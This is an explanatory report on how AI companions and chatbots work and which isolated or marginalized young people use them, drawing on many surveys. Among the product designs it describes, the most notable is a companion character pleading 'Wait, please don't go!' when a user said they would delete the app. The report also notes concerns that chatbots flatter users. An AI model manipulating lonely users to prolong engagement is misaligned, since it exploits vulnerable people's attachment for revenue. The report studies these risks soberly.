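# Benefits and risks of AI companions for isolated and marginalized young people

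## What AI companions are and which young people are at issue

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company has designed, or a user has set up, to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Companies sell apps such as Replika and Nomi for this purpose. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, but people also talk to them about their day, their worries and their families. Companion use means using either kind of chatbot for company or emotional support.

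The young people at issue are aged about 13 to 24 and have too few accepting relatives or friends, or too little care. Some face stigma because of their sexual orientation, gender identity, disability or race. Others are poor, bullied or alone. A chatbot answers them at any hour and is often free. People disagree about whether this helps them, and part of the disagreement is about how the products work.

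### How a companion works

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion products in September 2025. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process* describes them as systems that simulate human communication and relationships, mostly through text chat, with a character or "persona" that users can typically customize. These systems run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model has no assigned character and keeps nothing between conversations. Developers add a character and memory by inserting text into the prompt, which the model processes before producing each reply.

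On Character.AI, users write characters for other people to talk to. A creator can add a short description, an opening message, a longer description of up to 500 characters and a free-form "definition" of up to 32,000. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million of the opening messages and found that only 33% of characters had the longer description and 4% had a definition. For characters with neither, the model generates replies from only a few lines of instruction. Replika instead gives new users a long questionnaire about what they want and about their mental health.

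AI companions remember earlier conversations by searching stored memories. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes one design. When the user sends a message, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieves stored memories whose numbers are similar enough to pass a fixed threshold. It then builds a prompt from those memories, the most recent messages, a profile of the user and the new message. The model generates its reply from that prompt, and the software saves the exchange as a new memory. When a companion asks about last week's exam, it does so because the search found a memory of the exam and the software added it to the prompt.

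Companies compete on how well their companions remember users. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that keeps summaries of each session, records of particular episodes and a running model of the user. In the company's own test, with another language model as the judge, scores for emotional intelligence were 11.4% higher with this system than when the model was given the entire chat history. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users liked references to the past that contained specific, correct details, but objected when a companion returned to something they considered settled or brought personal matters into an unrelated task. One participant described an attachment of six to seven years to an original character, with whom they had role-played on Character.AI, ChatGPT, Kimi and then Xingye.

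The last component is commercial. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so more use means more revenue, as *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) went through five of the most popular apps step by step with new accounts. All five had an in-app currency, and three gave a daily reward for opening the app. In Paradot, the researchers followed a notice that the character was forming memories and met a subscription offer before they could see any. When they told Nomi's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, its reply included "Wait, please don't go!" These are single observations from short sessions. They show that such designs are on the market, but not how often long-term users encounter them or how those users are affected.

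### Companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and the survey totals

The technical gap between the two kinds of product has narrowed. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as facts it has saved, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Companion apps now differ mostly in presentation. They advertise a relationship and give the character a face, a voice and a past. Replika's characters keep a diary of what they supposedly did while the user was away.

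Young people also confide in general-purpose chatbots. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22 about tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several said they regularly used these tools for emotional reasons. One of them, a nonbinary young adult with severe trust issues, felt safe because "you can just delete a ChatGPT log." But OpenAI warns in its help pages that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

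Surveys limited to companion apps therefore miss much of the behavior, but including every chatbot risks counting homework. The best-known figure on teenage use shows the second problem. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families. Its nationally representative survey covered 1,060 US teens aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these teens, 72% said they had interacted with AI companions at least once, and 52% said they did so at least a few times a month. The definition the teens saw described "digital friends or characters" and named Character.AI and Replika. It also included ChatGPT and Claude when teens used them as companions, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted.

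A few months later, the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 US teens of the same ages whether they ever used a chatbot of any kind. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that 64% did. That is lower than the first survey's figure for companions alone, even though companions are a subset of chatbots. The samples differ, and Pew asked about present habits, but it seems likely that many teens in the first survey were thinking of fairly ordinary chats.

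The two surveys' results are closer on narrower questions. In Common Sense Media's survey, 12% of all teens used companions for emotional or mental health support, and in Pew's, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media also found that 9% of all teens used companions as a friend or best friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. The total for social uses, which also included role-play and conversation practice, was 33%.

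Robb and Mann's other findings are less alarming than the headline number. The most common reasons for use were entertainment (30% of users) and curiosity (28%), and 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions. But a third of users had at some point discussed a serious matter with a companion instead of a person, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Robb and Mann conclude that most teens treat the products pragmatically. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the organization's founder spoke instead of a generation "replacing human connection with machines." For teens in general, the survey better supports Robb and Mann's conclusion. However, 6% of users spent more time with companions than with friends. They may be the most important group for this report, but there were only about 45 of them in the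 sample, too few to say much about.

More recent figures also depend heavily on the question:

- Pew's wording in autumn 2025 was "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Among chatbot users aged 13 to 17, 18% said yes to emotional support or advice. This is the same result as the 12% of all teens, on a smaller base.
- For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), interviewers in March 2026 asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 how often they used AI for various purposes. Of those who used AI at all, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which works out at about a third of all the children.
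- For young adults, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who ever use chatbots in that way.

"Discussing feelings" sounds less serious than "emotional support," so more children will admit to it. Results also depend on who is surveyed. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) covers only teens who had already used a chatbot, of whom 30% in the United States, 34% in Brazil and 13% in France frequently used one to socialize. Two other large surveys used different questions. A Gallup study in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), found that 33% of people aged 15 to 22 used AI companions. A RAND survey, covered by HealthDay (2026), found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had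 turned to chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

### Isolated, lonely, marginalized

Isolation is having few supportive contacts. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships are too few or too shallow, and even people with many contacts can feel it. Marginalized young people face stigma or exclusion because of their identity, disability, race, poverty or family situation. Minority stress is the added strain of expecting prejudice, experiencing it and hiding parts of oneself to avoid it. A teenage girl who checks who is listening before she mentions her girlfriend is under this strain even when nobody mistreats her.

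Isolation and marginalization often occur together, but not always. A gay sixteen-year-old with accepting parents and close friends is marginalized but well supported. A straight boy from a well-off family may be badly isolated soon after moving to a town where he knows nobody, though he belongs to no stigmatized group.

Real cases tend to be more mixed. A young Black woman told Hopelab that she talked to ChatGPT about racial slights because her best friend, who was white, would not have understood them. A white nonbinary young adult who was estranged from their family had friends, but only of their own age, and used a chatbot for the advice that others get from a parent. Both would have counted as supported on a survey question about number of friends.

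### What each kind of evidence can show

A one-time survey can show how many people do something and which traits go together, but not which came first. In the 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Lonely children may seek out AI, or heavy use may crowd out better ways of coping, and the organization considers both possible. The first explanation would be selection, meaning that users and non-users already differed before the use began.

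Surveys also underrepresent some of the young people this report is about. Pew reached teens through their parents, and its results describe only teens who live with their parents. In 449 households, the parent did not consent to Pew contacting the teen. Young people who have left home, or whose parents would not want such questions asked, are less likely to appear in the data.

Interviews can capture some of what survey counts leave out. One of Hopelab's participants had switched to a chatbot to avoid burdening a friend who was going through a breakup. Few questionnaires would list that motive, but thirty interviews cannot show how common it is. Studies that question the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness rose before or after chatbot use did, though a third event, such as a change of school, may have caused both. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who uses the companion,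 so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them is probably an effect of the assignment. These trials are usually short and rely on volunteers, who may not resemble a teenager in crisis.

In the last method, researchers replace the human user with a language model that plays a person with a given background and talks to the companion. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika this way in long conversations on high-risk topics, then used another model to label the harms in the transcripts. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), the simulated user is given a persona and told to press the companion on a particular safety problem, while the companion model receives only its own character card, the conversation and a cue to respond. Such tests can find dangerous replies without exposing a child to them, but they do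 not show how often real users get these replies or how the replies affect them.

### The dispute

Robb and Mann recommend that nobody under 18 use AI companions until companies check ages properly and redesign the products, because until then "the potential for serious harm outweighs any benefits." Common Sense Media has backed legislation to ban them for minors, and it considers them especially risky for boys, teens with mental health problems and those going through major life changes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that loneliness can make people easier to manipulate, particularly when a system is built to foster a one-sided attachment. On this view, the people most drawn to companions are also the least able to bear the risks, because they have fewer friends or relatives who would notice something going wrong.

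The opposing case starts with what a young person would have without an AI companion. "If you have nothing else," the estranged young adult told Hopelab, "it just helps." Another participant, a Latinx young man, opened ChatGPT on a night when he felt empty and had no one to talk to. Lee and Joseph reviewed earlier studies in which some Replika users reported greater well-being, better relationships with other people and relief from suicidal thoughts. Those findings cover one app's users and cannot be assumed to apply to marginalized teenagers, but they suggest that companions may offer them some benefit.

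Both positions could be true of different people. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, describes the risks of companions as underexplored and probably dependent on the user, the use and the design of the software. The two sides disagree mainly about what lonely fifteen-year-olds would do without a chatbot. Supporters of a ban expect them to turn to a person sooner or later. Opponents expect that many would turn to nobody, because they had nobody to turn to when they first opened the app.

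## Which young people use chatbots for company and support

Black, bullied and disabled young people use chatbots for company or support more than other young people do, according to surveys. This fits the common belief that stigmatized young people use chatbots the most because they have the fewest people to confide in. For LGBTQ+ young people the results conflict, and in the United States many of them avoid AI altogether.

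### Two surveys that sort young people by how they use AI

The Rithm Project, a US nonprofit concerned with human connection in the age of AI, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a report it published in March 2026. According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer*, the researchers asked about friendship, belonging and loneliness as well as AI. They also dropped the term "AI companion" after testing it, because many young people attached a stigma to it, and asked about "AI characters" instead. They then sorted the respondents into four clusters:

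- 28% used AI rarely or never.
- 39% used it for information and tasks.
- 18% used it for personal and emotional support.
- 15% talked to AI characters or personas.

The cluster that hardly used AI was the most isolated and the poorest of the four, contrary to the common belief that isolated young people use AI the most. About 55% of its members were "conscious abstainers," who distrusted AI or thought it harmful. The rest were "non-participants," who did not know how to use AI or did not see how it would help them. These non-participants were especially lonely, anxious and sad.

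The researchers also split the 18% who used AI for support into two groups. "Social processors" confided in chatbots, but most always had a person to turn to as well. Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* notes that only 7% of "private processors" always did. Private processors were more than twice as likely as social processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more. Yet both groups said they had lots of friends, according to KEYT's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'*. A student who consulted on the study explained in the article that the number of friends, and even loneliness, barely predicted dependent use. Feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to were much better predictors. But chatbot use may also cause these feelings, since someone who has relied on a chatbot for months may start to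 feel that nobody else would listen.

Surgo Health, a US company that studies health behavior, questioned 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025, online and by telephone, in English and Spanish. It worked with Young Futures, a nonprofit for young people's digital well-being. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) gives the six segments that came out of the survey:

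- "Thriving light-touch pragmatists" (32%) have good support and keep AI at arm's length.
- "Low-use anxious skeptics" (10%) are distressed, distrust AI and keep away from it.
- "Worried strivers" (7%) are under heavy pressure and see AI as a threat to their future.
- "Curious low-concern learners" (10%) are confident and use AI to explore and solve problems.
- "High-hope, high-use skill-builders" (10%) use AI a great deal, for learning and creative work.
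- "Emotionally entangled superusers" (9%) are emotionally vulnerable and turn to AI for connection and coping when they lack support offline.

The remaining 22% had never used AI or did not know what it was.

MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that bullied young people were 3.6 times as likely as others to be superusers. Young people whose parents put them down, or who had experienced violence at home, were also among the heaviest users. Superusers are defined partly by their emotional vulnerability, which bullying increases, so the definition probably explains part of the link with bullying. The Jed Foundation reports that Hispanic AI users were more likely than others to be superusers. But superusers made up only 9% of the sample, or about 120 people, so comparisons between ethnic groups among them are rough.

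### LGBTQ+ young people

In the Rithm survey, 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents were conscious abstainers, compared with 13.5% of the others. Groos, in *It's there when people aren't*, reports that LGBTQ+ respondents also had the lowest rates of nearly every high-risk behavior measured, including dependence, emotional reliance on AI and using it in place of people. They were more anxious than their peers and more often felt like a burden or had no one to turn to, so better support does not explain the low rates. Dependent use was less common among them even though two of those feelings predicted it in the sample as a whole.

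Groos put this to Will Liem, a researcher who runs an advisory council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ+ teens. Liem had planned to build an AI tool with LGBTQ+ teens, and many were keen at first. During 2025, a lot of them turned against the idea after reading about AI's environmental harm, the exploitation of workers and the ethics of training data. One, who hoped to become an artist, avoided AI because they saw it as the opposite of human creativity. Liem thinks young people whom institutions have treated badly learn early to ask who benefits from a system and who gets hurt, and that they ask the same about AI.

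Surgo's results are similar. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 47% of LGBTQ+ respondents had never used AI or were low-use skeptics, compared with 31% of all respondents. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found lower use among LGBTQ+ adults, in a survey of 73 people.

The low rates of risky behavior among LGBTQ+ respondents in the Rithm survey are harder to interpret than their high rate of abstaining. People who avoid AI cannot depend on it, so abstaining lowers a group's rate of dependence. Excluding conscious abstainers leaves 66% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 86.5% of the others. If these two groups depended on AI equally often, the overall rate of dependence would still be about a quarter lower among LGBTQ+ respondents. Groos doesn't report rates for users alone. She does report that LGBTQ+ youth were more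 likely to hide their AI use from other people, an exception to the pattern of lower risk. Those who hide it might also play it down in a questionnaire.

In 2024 Hopelab found that transgender and nonbinary young people were more likely than cisgender ones to have conversations with chatbots. This may not conflict with Rithm's newer finding, because a person can have conversations with a chatbot without depending on it. Attitudes may also have changed between Hopelab's research and the newer surveys, since the teens Liem worked with were enthusiastic before they were hostile.

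*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in Australia, conducted for the country's online safety regulator in February and March 2026. Teens who were gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer, asexual, pansexual or still working out their sexuality were more likely than others to have used a companion app. They were also more likely to have talked to a chatbot about their feelings, asked it for mental health advice or used it for role-play. These differences were statistically significant, but the group included only 96 teens, and only 8% of all the children surveyed had ever used a companion app. The survey included just 34 transgender and gender-diverse children, too few to analyze separately.

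Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 US children aged 9 to 17 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). LGBTQ+ children were about as likely as the others to have used an AI chatbot or companion (66% compared with 68%). The sample included 80 LGBTQ+ children, so the 66% figure could easily be ten points too high or too low.

### Race and income

The most consistent finding is that Black young people are more likely than White young people to use chatbots for support. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, 21% of Black teens had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten Hispanic or White teens (*Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*). Black teens were also more likely than White teens to have chatted casually with one (22% against 14%). Surgo asked only about daily or weekly use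 for emotional or mental health support and found a proportionally wider gap, with 18% of Black youth and 6% of White youth reporting such use.

RAND's survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, also from late 2025, found a similar pattern. Among those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, Black youth were more likely than White youth to do so at least monthly. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) describes them as more than five times as likely, but 5.45 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences in likelihood when the behavior is common. Odds are the share who do something divided by the share who do not. If 40% of White users sought advice at least monthly, their odds would be 0.67, and odds 5.45 times as high would mean that about 78% of Black users did, roughly double the share. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence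 interval from 1.44 to 20.66.

Some of the racial gap reflects differences in overall chatbot and internet use. According to Pew figures reported by the news site KION, just under 70% of Black and Hispanic teens had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of White teens. Pew also found that 55% of Black teens and 52% of Hispanic teens were online "almost constantly," about twice the share of White teens, as Dataconomy reports. But overall use can't explain the whole gap, because Hispanic teens used chatbots about as much as Black teens but turned to them for emotional support about as rarely as White teens did. Based on the Pew figures, roughly 30% of Black teens who used chatbots turned to them for emotional support, compared with 17% of White teens who used them.

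RAND's researchers suggest that Black youth may have less access to professional help, or may expect clinicians to be less responsive to their needs, but they did not test either explanation. Using AI more for support does not necessarily mean having a troubled relationship with it. Black AI users in the Surgo study were more likely than others to be "skill-builders", who use AI heavily and are optimistic about it. Students who work with a chatbot every day can also turn to it for support.

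Findings for Hispanic youth depend on the measure. Pew asked teens aged 13 to 17 whether they had ever sought emotional support from a chatbot, and Hispanic and White teens had done so at similar rates. But Hispanic youth were overrepresented among Surgo's "superusers", people up to age 24 who showed a pattern of heavy use and emotional need.

The evidence on poverty is also split. Rithm found that young people from low-income households were only about a third as likely as others to engage with AI, although they were much lonelier. KEYT reports that 21% of low-income youth felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of high-income youth, and that 34% felt a strong sense of belonging at school, compared with 62%. Pew found a far smaller income gap, with 62% of teens in households earning more than $75,000 a year using ChatGPT, compared with 52% in poorer households.

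Character.AI, by contrast, was more popular among lower- and middle-income teens than among richer ones. Pew found that 14% of lower- and middle-income teens used it (cited in Gallagher, 2025, *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*). One in five teens in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. In the Surgo study, young people whose families received government assistance were more likely to be skill-builders, and 12% of those in financial difficulty were superusers, compared with 9% overall. Poorer young people seem less likely to use AI at all, but more reliant on it when they do.

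### Disability, special educational needs and loneliness

Most of the evidence on disabled children comes from Britain. Internet Matters, a nonprofit that advises families on online safety, surveyed 1,000 children and 2,000 parents in 2025. Its report, *Me, myself & AI* (2025), classed children as "vulnerable" if they received special educational needs support, had a formal plan for education, health and care, or had a physical or mental health condition that required professional help. Of these children, 71% used chatbots, compared with 62% of their peers. According to The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI*, they were also nearly three times as likely as their peers to use companion apps such as Character.AI or Replika. Some 23% said they used chatbots because they had no one else to talk to, and 16% were looking for a friend.

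In Internet Matters' next survey, *Every Child Safe Online* (2026), 390 children with additional needs spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes a week on AI tools, compared with 1 hour and 15 minutes for 871 other children. The children with additional needs also spent more time online overall, 26 hours a week compared with 21. That explains only some of the difference, because AI took up about 8% of their online time and 6% of their peers'. The question grouped ChatGPT with Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI, so the extra 50 minutes could include a lot of help with reading or homework.

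In Australia, Herbert and colleagues also found more companion use among children with a disability, a category that made up a quarter of their sample and included neurodivergence and chronic disease. The difference was clearest among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, which suggests that distress may explain much of it and disability itself less. The British and Australian categories are too broad to show whether autistic children use companions more than other children do, because each may group autistic children with those who have diabetes or depression.

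Hopelab cites a Common Sense Media finding that young people who were lonely, or who found it harder to make friends, were more likely to use AI for social and emotional support. But Rithm's most isolated cluster hardly used AI. Both results make sense if some isolated young people have no use for chatbots or don't know how to use them, while others talk to them a great deal.

### Why the surveys disagree

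The studies measure different kinds of chatbot use. Thorn asked whether children had ever used "an AI chatbot or companion," with ChatGPT as an example, so a child who had used it once for homework would count. RAND asked about mental health advice, which leaves out a teenager who talks to a chatbot boyfriend every night but never asks for such advice. Herbert and colleagues sorted products by how companies marketed them, counting Character.AI as a companion and ChatGPT as an assistant. With such different definitions, LGBTQ+ teens could easily be average in overall use, above average in companion use and below average in dependence.

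Chatbot use also varies with age. In RAND's survey, the odds of having sought mental health advice from a chatbot were nearly four times as high for 18- to 21-year-olds as for 12- to 14-year-olds. A sample that includes people up to age 24 therefore represents a rather different group from one that stops at 17. Younger teens may also be unsure of their sexual orientation or unwilling to state it. In the Australian survey, 13% of teens chose not to answer the question about sexual orientation, more than the 8% who identified as sexually diverse.

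Young people's use of chatbots is also changing quickly. In RAND's 2024 survey, 13.1% of young people had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, about two-thirds of the share in 2025. Early users of a new product tend to be unusual, so a group that stood out among them may not stand out once the product is widely used.

Recruitment is the most serious problem for this subject. Thorn and the Australian researchers, like Pew, reached children through their parents. Such samples can miss teenagers who have left home and those in foster care, who may have no parent on the survey company's panel. A teenager who has not come out at home may tick "straight" in case a parent sees the screen. Thorn acknowledges that children in unsupportive or highly restrictive homes may be less likely to take part, and Herbert and colleagues warn that some children may have concealed companion use from their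 parents. The teens who are recorded as LGBTQ+ in these samples probably have more accepting families than LGBTQ+ teens in general. If rejection at home drives teens to chatbots, the surveys understate how much LGBTQ+ teens use them.

Recruiting respondents through parents does not explain why two surveys found LGBTQ+ youth avoiding AI. Both surveys included people aged 18 to 24, who don't need a parent's permission to answer. The surveys that relied on parents found that LGBTQ+ children used AI as much as other children or more. If recruitment were the main reason the surveys disagree, these results should have been reversed.

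### Low average use and a reliant minority

A group can use chatbots less than others on average and still contain more people who depend on them. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 teenagers. In the first, 47 never use a chatbot for company, 47 use one for an hour a week, and 6 use one for 15 hours a week. In the second, 30 never use one, 68 use one for two hours a week, and 2 use one for 15 hours a week. The first group has a lower average, about 1.4 hours a week compared with 1.7, but three times as many heavy users. A report based only on averages would describe the first group as cautious about chatbots, which is true of most of its members but far from true of the six heavy users.

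In the data, low-income youth come closest to this pattern. Their overall use is lower, but slightly more of those in financial difficulty are superusers. The evidence is weaker for LGBTQ+ youth. Their high rate of abstaining, their tendency to hide AI use, and the Australian results are all compatible with a reliant minority, but Rithm looked for dependence directly and found less of it among LGBTQ+ respondents than among others.

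Probably a little under a tenth of all young people are reliant on chatbots. Hopelab cites Rithm data showing that nearly half of the teens who use chatbots for emotional support turn to them more often than to the people in their lives. If that also holds for Rithm's support cluster, which is 18% of those surveyed, then 8% or 9% of everyone surveyed turn to chatbots more often than to people. Surgo classed a similar share, 9%, as superusers, but the two definitions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence.

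Numbers this small make marginalized groups hard to study. If 9% of LGBTQ+ youth were superusers, a sample with 80 LGBTQ+ youth, like Thorn's, would include about seven superusers. Researchers could not reliably tell that rate from 14%, even though at 14% about one and a half times as many would be relying on a chatbot in place of people.

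## Why young people without human support turn to a chatbot

Young people often turn to a chatbot when they have a problem they can't take to anyone. A parent has brushed it off, a therapist costs too much, or telling a friend feels risky. A chatbot is free, answers at once and seems private, and if the first answer helps, the young person may go back for more. Surveys provide better evidence for why young people first turn to chatbots than for whether a helpful answer brings them back. They also show that many young people who confide in chatbots get help from humans too.

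### A problem and no one to tell

Many young people in distress get no professional help. In the US, 18% of those aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, and 40% of that group received no mental health care, according to federal figures cited in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025).

Surgo Health's second study, with the Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention nonprofit, used the same respondents as the study that produced the six segments. It found that 12% used generative AI, mostly general-purpose chatbots, for their mental health, but accounts differ on whether this means 12% of all the young people surveyed or 12% of those who reported mental health struggles. MacPhee and Sgaier use the whole sample in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, even though they head the two organizations and the Jed Foundation's own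 press release uses the narrower group. A Surgo researcher in WCBM's *Youth and AI* also uses the narrower group, and adds that about half the sample had struggled in the past two years. The narrower group is probably right, which would mean that the users made up about 6% of the sample, or roughly 80 people.

Of these users, 65% said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it would still be a majority. According to MacPhee and Sgaier, young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know that professional help was possible.

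WCBM makes the comparison in the other direction, reporting that AI users were 2.3 times as likely as other struggling young people to name a lack of caregiver support as a barrier to care. The two results are compatible. Vilcarino gives the share of users with unsupportive caregivers as 46%, which would put the share among the other young people at about 20%. On those figures, about 24% of struggling young people with unsupportive caregivers used AI for their mental health, compared with 8% of the rest. Unsupportive caregivers therefore make a large difference, but about three-quarters of the young people who had them did not turn to AI. Some of the difference may come from how severe the problems are, since young people in severe distress may have more conflict at home and also look for help in more places.

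Practical barriers add to the problem. Shums Alikhan, the study's lead researcher, listed transportation, cost and insurance in an interview with Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. Teenagers often have to involve their parents to overcome these barriers. Surgo's Hannah Kemp told MindSite News that to find a therapist, young people may have to work out what their insurance covers and then raise the subject with parents they do not want to burden. Most already have a chatbot on their phone. In Australia, Wark's *Young Australians turning to AI for mental health help* also links the high price of professional care to a 2026 poll in New South Wales, in which 29% of teenagers said they used generative AI for mental health support.

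### Many users also have human help

Lack of care doesn't seem to be the only reason young people turn to chatbots. Surveys by RAND, a US research organization, suggest that chatbot users are not mostly people without care. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (RAND, 2026) reports that in the second survey, in November 2025, 19.2% of the 1,009 respondents had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, about the same as the 19.8% who had received counseling from a mental health professional.

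McBain and colleagues surveyed the first 1,058 respondents in February and March 2025, not in 2024 as AJMC reports, so the rise from 13.1% took only about nine months. Some of the rise may come from a change in wording, because the first survey asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous, and the second added "stressed." A student who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

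In the second survey, young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice. People in distress probably try several sources of help at once. Chatbot use did not differ significantly between rural and metropolitan areas, which surprised the study's co-author Hao Yu (*AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Harvard Gazette, 2026). Rural areas have a severe shortage of child psychiatrists, so one would expect more young people there to rely on chatbots. Poorer internet access may offset this effect, or the survey may have been too small to detect it.

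English research has similar findings. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed had turned to chatbots for mental health support, mostly alongside conventional help. Use was markedly higher among marginalized and vulnerable adolescents. The overall figure is far below RAND's, but RAND's question covered everyday sadness and nerves, and its sample included people up to age 21.

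In Surgo's results, about two-thirds of users said they might use AI alongside professional care, and a third used it as a substitute. Those who used it as a substitute were two and a half times as likely to say they had not known that professional help was possible. MacPhee and Sgaier describe about a third of users as having no other source of support, which is a stronger claim because someone without a therapist may still talk to a sister or a teacher. In either case, the group contains fewer than 30 people.

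Alikhan told Hepburn that younger respondents, boys, Black and Hispanic youth and those in financial hardship may be more likely to use AI as a substitute for care. But in RAND's second survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. Both findings could hold if boys ask chatbots less often, but those who do ask have fewer other sources of help. Surgo's group is too small to settle this.

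### Telling a person can feel unsafe

Some problems are hard to bring up even with parents who would listen. In a Thorn survey, 27% of children said someone online had sent them sexual messages or nude images, asked them for a nude image or pressured them to appear on camera in a sexual way. Of those children, 15% confided in a chatbot or asked it for guidance afterward, compared with 7% of children who had faced bullying or discomfort online, according to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026).

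The 15% amounts to about 40 children, or 4% of everyone surveyed. But 31% of the children who had used a chatbot had asked it for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them.

Shame is one likely reason. Nearly half of the children who told nobody about a sexual interaction said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged. Fear of punishment may be another. Thorn found that 47% of children had used a platform before they reached its minimum age, usually by lying about their age. Of these children, 41% had had an online sexual interaction, compared with 13% of the others. Many would have to admit breaking the rules in order to tell a parent what had happened.

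LGBTQ+ children may have even more to hide. A gay boy whose blackmailer is another boy, for example, may have to come out to his parents before he can ask them for help. In Thorn's survey, 38% of LGBTQ+ children reported an online sexual interaction with someone they believed was an adult, compared with 21% of other children. 13% said someone had threatened to expose sexual images of them, compared with 3% of the others, but the 13% is only about ten children, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

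In RAND's second survey, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one that they did so. AJMC reports that 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. It presents these as shares of the users who had told someone, but they are more likely shares of all users, because otherwise more than half of those who had told someone would have told neither a friend nor a trusted adult. If they are shares of all users, only about one user in six had told a trusted adult.

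RAND asked whether users had told anyone about using the chatbot, so the 63% who hadn't may still have talked to someone about their problems. A girl whose mother knows about her panic attacks, but not that she asks ChatGPT about them, would count among that 63%. Others may not have mentioned the chatbot because using it seemed as ordinary as a web search.

Some young people may also fear how adults would react. Saanvi Arora, a 21-year-old student who campaigns for better mental health services, told MindSite News that she thinks young people like not having to worry that saying the wrong thing will bring the police.

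### What LGBTQ+ adults say for and against chatbots

The most detailed account of how people weigh these considerations comes from a survey of adults. In August and September 2026, Hobbs and colleagues, researchers in a community of LGBTQ+ people who work on AI called Queer in AI, surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ adults and 13 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked about 15 situations involving mental health, relationships, or gender and sexual health, and invited participants to explain their answers. Participants repeatedly mentioned what other help they had, how private a chatbot seemed and how good they thought its advice would be.

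Participants with supportive friends or relatives often preferred to talk to them. Several without such support said they had nobody else. One transgender participant had friends who did not understand what being transgender was like. Another participant used AI because it was free but would have preferred "an actual therapist in all cases."

The desire for privacy could be a reason to confide in a chatbot or to withhold information from it. One participant had asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning, because they had not yet come out to the people around them. Another, who otherwise liked AI, would not mention his gender or sexual orientation to it in case the government was using chatbots to track transgender people. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who have not come out are among those with the most to lose if a company leaks their conversations.

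Participants also disagreed about the quality of the advice. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected a chatbot to be less biased than the people there. Others doubted that a system without a body, a gender or a life of its own could understand their situation, or thought it would only tell them what they wanted to hear. Some worried that regular use would weaken their thinking. Only one participant mentioned the environmental impact, which had helped turn many of the teenagers on Liem's advisory council against AI.

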